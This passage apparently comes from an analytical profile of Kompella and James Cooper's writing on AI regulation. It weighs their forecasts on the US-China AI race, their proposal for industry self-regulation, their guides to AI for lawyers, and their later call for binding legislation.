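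Kompella used the talk to ask whether a machine could give a TED talk, and an AI had written the second half. Like his first BusinessLine column that month, the experiment showed that a program could produce usable sentences in 2020, though a human still had to choose the subject and make an audience laugh. He expected change to be gradual, and had told Analytics Insight that February that the transition to AI would "play out over the next 5 to 10 years". ChatGPT came out less than three years later and brought AI into many offices sooner than his estimate suggests, although that period runs until 2030.

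In January 2021 he gave a keynote on AI ethics to science and engineering professors attending a course in Jammu, in northern India. He told them that people were right to be excited about AI but should not ignore its ethics.

By 2025 he was giving lawyers more specific advice. On 28 February he joined a panel for the San Diego chapter of the Federal Bar Association with Judge Allison Goddard and James Cooper, his co-author on two legal guides. Their slides, *Beyond the Hype* (Goddard, Cooper and Kompella, 2025), listed confidentiality, security, bias and complacency as the main concerns about generative AI in a judge's chambers. The three recommended checking that a supplier does not train its models on what users type, verifying every answer and having a written policy. They advised against using open-source tools for research, but on another slide they raised the possibility of running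 an open-source model on one's own computers, which can be more private because confidential papers need never leave the building.

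## Books and articles on AI regulation with James Cooper, 2022 to 2026

James Cooper and Kompella had been writing together for about three years when they sat on the San Diego panel in 2025. Cooper is a professor at California Western School of Law in San Diego and has directed its international legal studies programme. He and Kompella wrote two opinion articles for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, and two short guides for West Academic, an American law publisher. Both men signed all four works and did not say who wrote which part, so the views belong to both.

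### The forecast on China

Cooper and Kompella's first article, *No, China is not winning the AI race*, appeared in The Hill on 3 February 2022, according to Thinkers360. They agreed that AI needs large amounts of data but rejected some commentators' conclusion that the West had already lost the race. Those commentators often argued that China had more data, which a government can collect in large amounts by watching its citizens closely.

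Kompella and Cooper argued that, other things being equal, countries with strong privacy laws produce better AI, because developers there must put their systems through more scrutiny. Their example was American law on fair lending and credit bureaus. A bank that must give reasons for refusing a loan has to find out what its software is doing, and may find a mistake that a less careful bank would miss. They expected the better-tested systems to find buyers abroad as well, since companies sell AI worldwide.

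They also thought China's government would hold back its own industry. It had recently imposed harsh new rules on technology companies and, in their view, was abandoning digital and creative businesses that train talent for other industries. They doubted China would automate its factories very far, because so many people work in them and mass layoffs could cause unrest.

Cooper and Kompella wrote that the United States had bipartisan support for AI, universities that attract the best science students from around the world, and the most venture capital. They also saw an advantage in American disputes over facial recognition, which San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using, because they thought such disputes revealed the technology's limits and would help lawmakers write good rules. They called the contest "the United States's game to lose" but hoped that the two countries would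 work together on problems such as climate change.

Nearly five years later, the forecast has held up for the most advanced models. The strongest public models in late 2026 are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), former White House adviser R. David Edelman said estimates of the American lead ranged from three to eighteen months. The gap has been small enough to cause alarm. Rahul Batra of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, notes that experts called the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

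The result is less clear if the race is about using AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in the same discussion that American companies are trying to build AI that can do any mental work a human can, while China's government mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Brookings puts China ahead in physical AI, which includes robots. Edelman added that some American companies admit in private that they use Chinese open models, despite their unease, because the models cost about 5 per cent as much.

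Cooper and Kompella's reasons have not held up as well as their forecast. When they wrote, the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Mondaq's *Regulating AI* pointed out around then, and China had introduced one the year before. The European Union had the best-known privacy law, but none of today's strongest models is European. Cooper and Kompella could reply that other things were not equal, because Chinese courts do little to restrain the state and Europe has less capital. That is fair, but privacy law then explains very little of the American lead. Developers trained the leading language models largely on text copied from the web, usually without asking the people who wrote it, and a strict privacy law would have made this harder. The argument works better for lending, where a wrong decision harms a particular person and the bank has to answer for it.

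The prediction about factories was wrong. Edelman said that while Americans were looking at test scores, the Chinese were "wiring the factory floor". The harsh rules of 2021 may have harmed China somewhat, but they did not stop its AI companies from catching up to within months of the leaders. Alibaba, which Chinese regulators fined heavily that year, now makes some of the world's most popular open models.

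Money was a better reason. Chan cited estimates that American companies would spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in the following year. But according to Edelman, established technology companies provide most of the money for data centres from their advertising and other income, so venture capital has mattered less than the article suggested.

Cooper and Kompella said almost nothing about computer chips. In October 2022, eight months after their article, the American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Chan said the controls limit the computing power of Chinese laboratories and slow their progress, but also push China to build its own chip industry. Cooper and Kompella could hardly have foreseen the controls, but the American lead, which they credited to the freedom to experiment, now depends partly on a trade restriction.

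American AI has also become less dependable for foreign customers. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Access returned on 1 July, but Edelman had already heard Europeans worry about being cut off. A foreign company with that worry may prefer a slightly weaker Chinese model that it can run on its own machines.

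### Alternatives to a general AI law

Their second article followed the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate "increasingly powerful" AI systems. In *AI regulation is not a silver bullet*, published in The Hill on 5 June, Cooper and Kompella (2023) complained that Washington had so far produced only statements of principle, and compared its efforts to a university faculty meeting where everyone plans to make a plan. The White House had its AI Bill of Rights and the Senate majority leader had a framework for future legislation, but neither was law.

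Cooper and Kompella were also reluctant to copy Europe. The EU was about to pass its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and applies stricter rules to the riskier ones. They liked the sorting but feared a "regulatory chokehold" on the industry. They said only rich companies could afford to follow the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), properly. If compliance cost every company €200,000 a year, a start-up with sales of €2 million would spend a tenth of its income on it, while a company with sales of €20 billion would spend 0.001%. A law written partly to restrain the biggest companies can therefore protect them from competition.

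Sixteen months earlier, Kompella and Cooper had said that strong privacy law leads to better AI. Both claims can be true if the law improves the products that survive and drives some small companies out of business. But a legislator would need to know which effect is larger, and they did not discuss that.

The AI Act became law in 2024, and "chokehold" now looks too strong a word for that law alone. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief that draws on research with companies, reports that they have more trouble with the overlap between the Act and other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices, than with the Act itself. A company that makes software for reading X-rays may have to comply with both. Cooper and Kompella were right to worry about the total burden, and small companies are the least able to pay lawyers to sort out contradictory rules.

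Kompella and Cooper described China's policy as a "blooming walled garden" in which the government promotes local companies. The government had also moved quickly on generative AI, proposing that products like ChatGPT need official approval before release. They thought China might export its rules along with its Belt and Road Initiative investments. In 2022, by contrast, they had emphasised how much the government was restricting the country's technology industry.

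In most other countries they found non-binding guidelines with no penalties. They argued that "without enforcement, there is little point" in rules that only write down norms. They therefore suggested a combination of measures meant to be stronger than guidelines but less of a burden on companies than a general AI law.

One was the self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its own members and may have the power to punish breaches. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would first commit publicly to ethical standards. Independent auditors would then check whether they complied, and outside bodies would certify those that did. Existing laws on product safety, consumer protection and discrimination would still apply to products containing AI. Sector regulators could add more detailed rules,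 as Britain was then considering.

#### Autocorrect and a criminal charge

To explain why the rules should vary, Cooper and Kompella compared a faulty autocorrect with an AI error that leads to a criminal charge. The same error rate can be harmless in one case and intolerable in the other. If a phone gets one word in a thousand wrong, someone who types 2,000 words a day spends a few seconds fixing two mistakes. If police software misidentifies one face in a thousand, a force that runs 5,000 searches a year will get five names wrong.

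Autocorrect doesn't need a rule for its mistakes because the typist can see and undo them. A suspect wrongly matched by facial recognition software may not learn that software was involved until after an arrest, and a later apology doesn't restore a lost job or the time spent in a cell. In 2020, Detroit police held Robert Williams for about thirty hours after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter on video. A sensible rule for police would therefore require more accurate software and also forbid arrests based on a match alone.

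Cooper and Kompella acknowledged that the EU's risk categories follow the same reasoning, so they objected mainly to the burden the AI Act imposes. Sorting by use is harder with a model like ChatGPT, which can fix a spelling mistake or draft a police report, because its developer cannot know in advance which it will do. The EU added separate duties for the makers of such general-purpose models, but the 2023 article does not address the problem.

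#### Whether a voluntary body can enforce its rules

Cooper and Kompella dismissed government guidelines because they had no penalties, but proposed industry bodies that companies would join voluntarily. They said only that it would be "all the better" if these bodies could punish members. FINRA can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the business, but it is a poor example of voluntary regulation because American law requires most firms that trade shares for the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supervises it. An AI company that disliked a fine from a voluntary body could resign, so by Cooper and Kompella's own standard such a body is little better than a guideline.

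The best reply is that customers can make resignation expensive. The big payment card companies wrote their own security standard for shops and enforce it through contracts. A shop that ignores it can face charges from its bank or lose the ability to take cards. If hospitals and insurers refused to buy uncertified AI, a company that lost its certificate would lose those sales. Cooper and Kompella's proposal would also keep existing law in place, so a lender whose software discriminated could still be taken to court.

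But voluntary certification works best when a bad product harms the customer who bought it. A bank loses money if its fraud software fails. Cooper and Kompella used the wrongful charge to show how high the standard must be, but in that case the software's mistakes harm the suspect rather than the police who bought it, so the police have much less reason to insist on a certificate. A legislature would probably have to require the audit.

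Some evidence supports their concern about costs. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* summarises research by Larsen and Lee in which managers took AI ethics more seriously when regulation seemed likely, but adopted AI more slowly. This suggests that voluntary measures work partly because companies expect a law if they do nothing. Larsen and Lee also recommended better internal audits and outside examinations, even before any law requires them.

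Kompella has a commercial interest in audits. He is a certified AI auditor, and TechTarget lists AI audits among the subjects RPA2AI advises clients on. The note about him under the 2023 article named the firm but did not mention audits, a service it may have added later.

### The guide for lawyers

Cooper and Kompella (2024) turned from governments to the legal profession in *A Short & Happy Guide to Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers*. West Academic published the book on 11 November 2024 in a series of informal introductions to legal subjects. It is for judges, court administrators, paralegals and students as well as practising lawyers. It covers the basics of AI, its effects on fields from criminal to employment law, and its ethics and regulation.

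In its description of the book, the publisher promises "no technical mumbo-jumbo" and something like ChatGPT, "just funnier and with fewer hallucinations". Cooper and Kompella say there that they read hundreds of articles, reports and corporate manuals and distilled them for busy readers. The book is therefore a digest of other people's work, much as *Practical Artificial Intelligence* was a primer for managers.

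The joke about hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, was topical. In her write-up of the TechTarget podcast interview with Cooper and Kompella, Esther Shittu mentions a lawyer who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Some law firms had responded by blocking general access to AI tools, while others were selling their own. Cooper and Kompella said on the podcast that there were plenty of books about AI for lawyers, but few concentrated on using it ethically.

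Kompella argues that AI ethics reaches everyday practice through lawyers. When a hospital buys software that decides which patients a doctor should see first, for example, everyone may agree that it should be fair. The hospital's lawyer can turn that principle into a contract that requires the supplier to provide test results for different groups of patients, allow an outside audit and pay for certain errors. A lawyer who has never heard of algorithmic bias will not think to ask for these terms.

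The argument has a limit, because lawyers work for their clients. The supplier's lawyer will try to remove the same clauses, and the patients have no lawyer negotiating for them. Better training will help patients only if the hospital wants to protect them or the law requires it to.

Cooper was more interested in what AI could do for people who cannot easily get legal help, such as those in the rural United States. He called AI a potential "game changer" for legal services. He also wanted law schools to teach students from the first year how to write instructions for AI tools and what the dangers of those tools are. Kompella overstated the problem when he claimed on the podcast that law schools taught no technology at all. Some American schools already offered courses on AI, though few required them.

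### The guide to governance and regulation

Their second guide, *A Short & Happy Guide to AI Governance and Regulation*, followed on 12 November 2025, according to West Academic, this time with Kompella's name first. The book covers industry standards, national and international policies and laws, and how organisations govern AI. California Western School of Law held a launch in San Diego on 23 January 2026. The authors gave a local television interview, and lawyers and academics from countries including Brazil, Switzerland and Japan took part in a panel that day.

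The publisher's description is much more forceful than the 2023 article. West Academic says countries must move beyond "good-on-paper strategies to real legislation" before people use AI in dangerous or irresponsible ways. It says that "non-regulation is not a plan" and that enforceable guardrails are essential. Without them, it warns, "we're in Westworld", a reference to the film and television series about a theme park whose robots attack the guests.

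Cooper and Kompella had already listed "coming guardrails" among America's advantages in 2022, and in 2023 they said that rules without enforcement achieve little. But in 2023 they focused mainly on ways to avoid "innovation-stifling regulation", starting with industry bodies. By late 2025 they were calling for legislation. Kompella had moved in the same direction on his own in his 2024 column on cloned voices, where he asked for regulation with clear enforcement guidelines.

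Their position therefore seems to have moved towards binding law, though perhaps not far. The publisher's description is written to sell the book, so it leaves out qualifications, and it doesn't specify what the legislation should contain. A law that required audits for police software but left autocorrect unregulated would meet the demand for enforceable guardrails and fit almost everything they wrote in 2023. It would also solve the problem of companies resigning from a voluntary body when it punishes them.

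### India and advanced AI

The 2023 article mentions India only in a list of countries developing national strategies for ethical AI. In April that year, the Indian government had told Parliament it was not planning an AI law. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) were still asking officials, companies and civil society groups whether the country needed new rules. India still has no single comprehensive AI law, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India*, but BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* cites a newspaper report that the technology ministry now thinks the time is right for one.

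Kompella's own list of work on Thinkers360 includes no article on what India should do, or on the danger of very advanced AI escaping human control. He has taught at least part of the first subject, in a November 2020 workshop on national AI policies that he gave to public relations managers at the Takshashila Institution, where he had studied public policy. Eleven days later he told the AI World Summit that regulating AI and using AI to make public policy were separate topics. For example, a city council regulates AI when it limits facial recognition, and uses AI to make policy when it plans bus routes with software.
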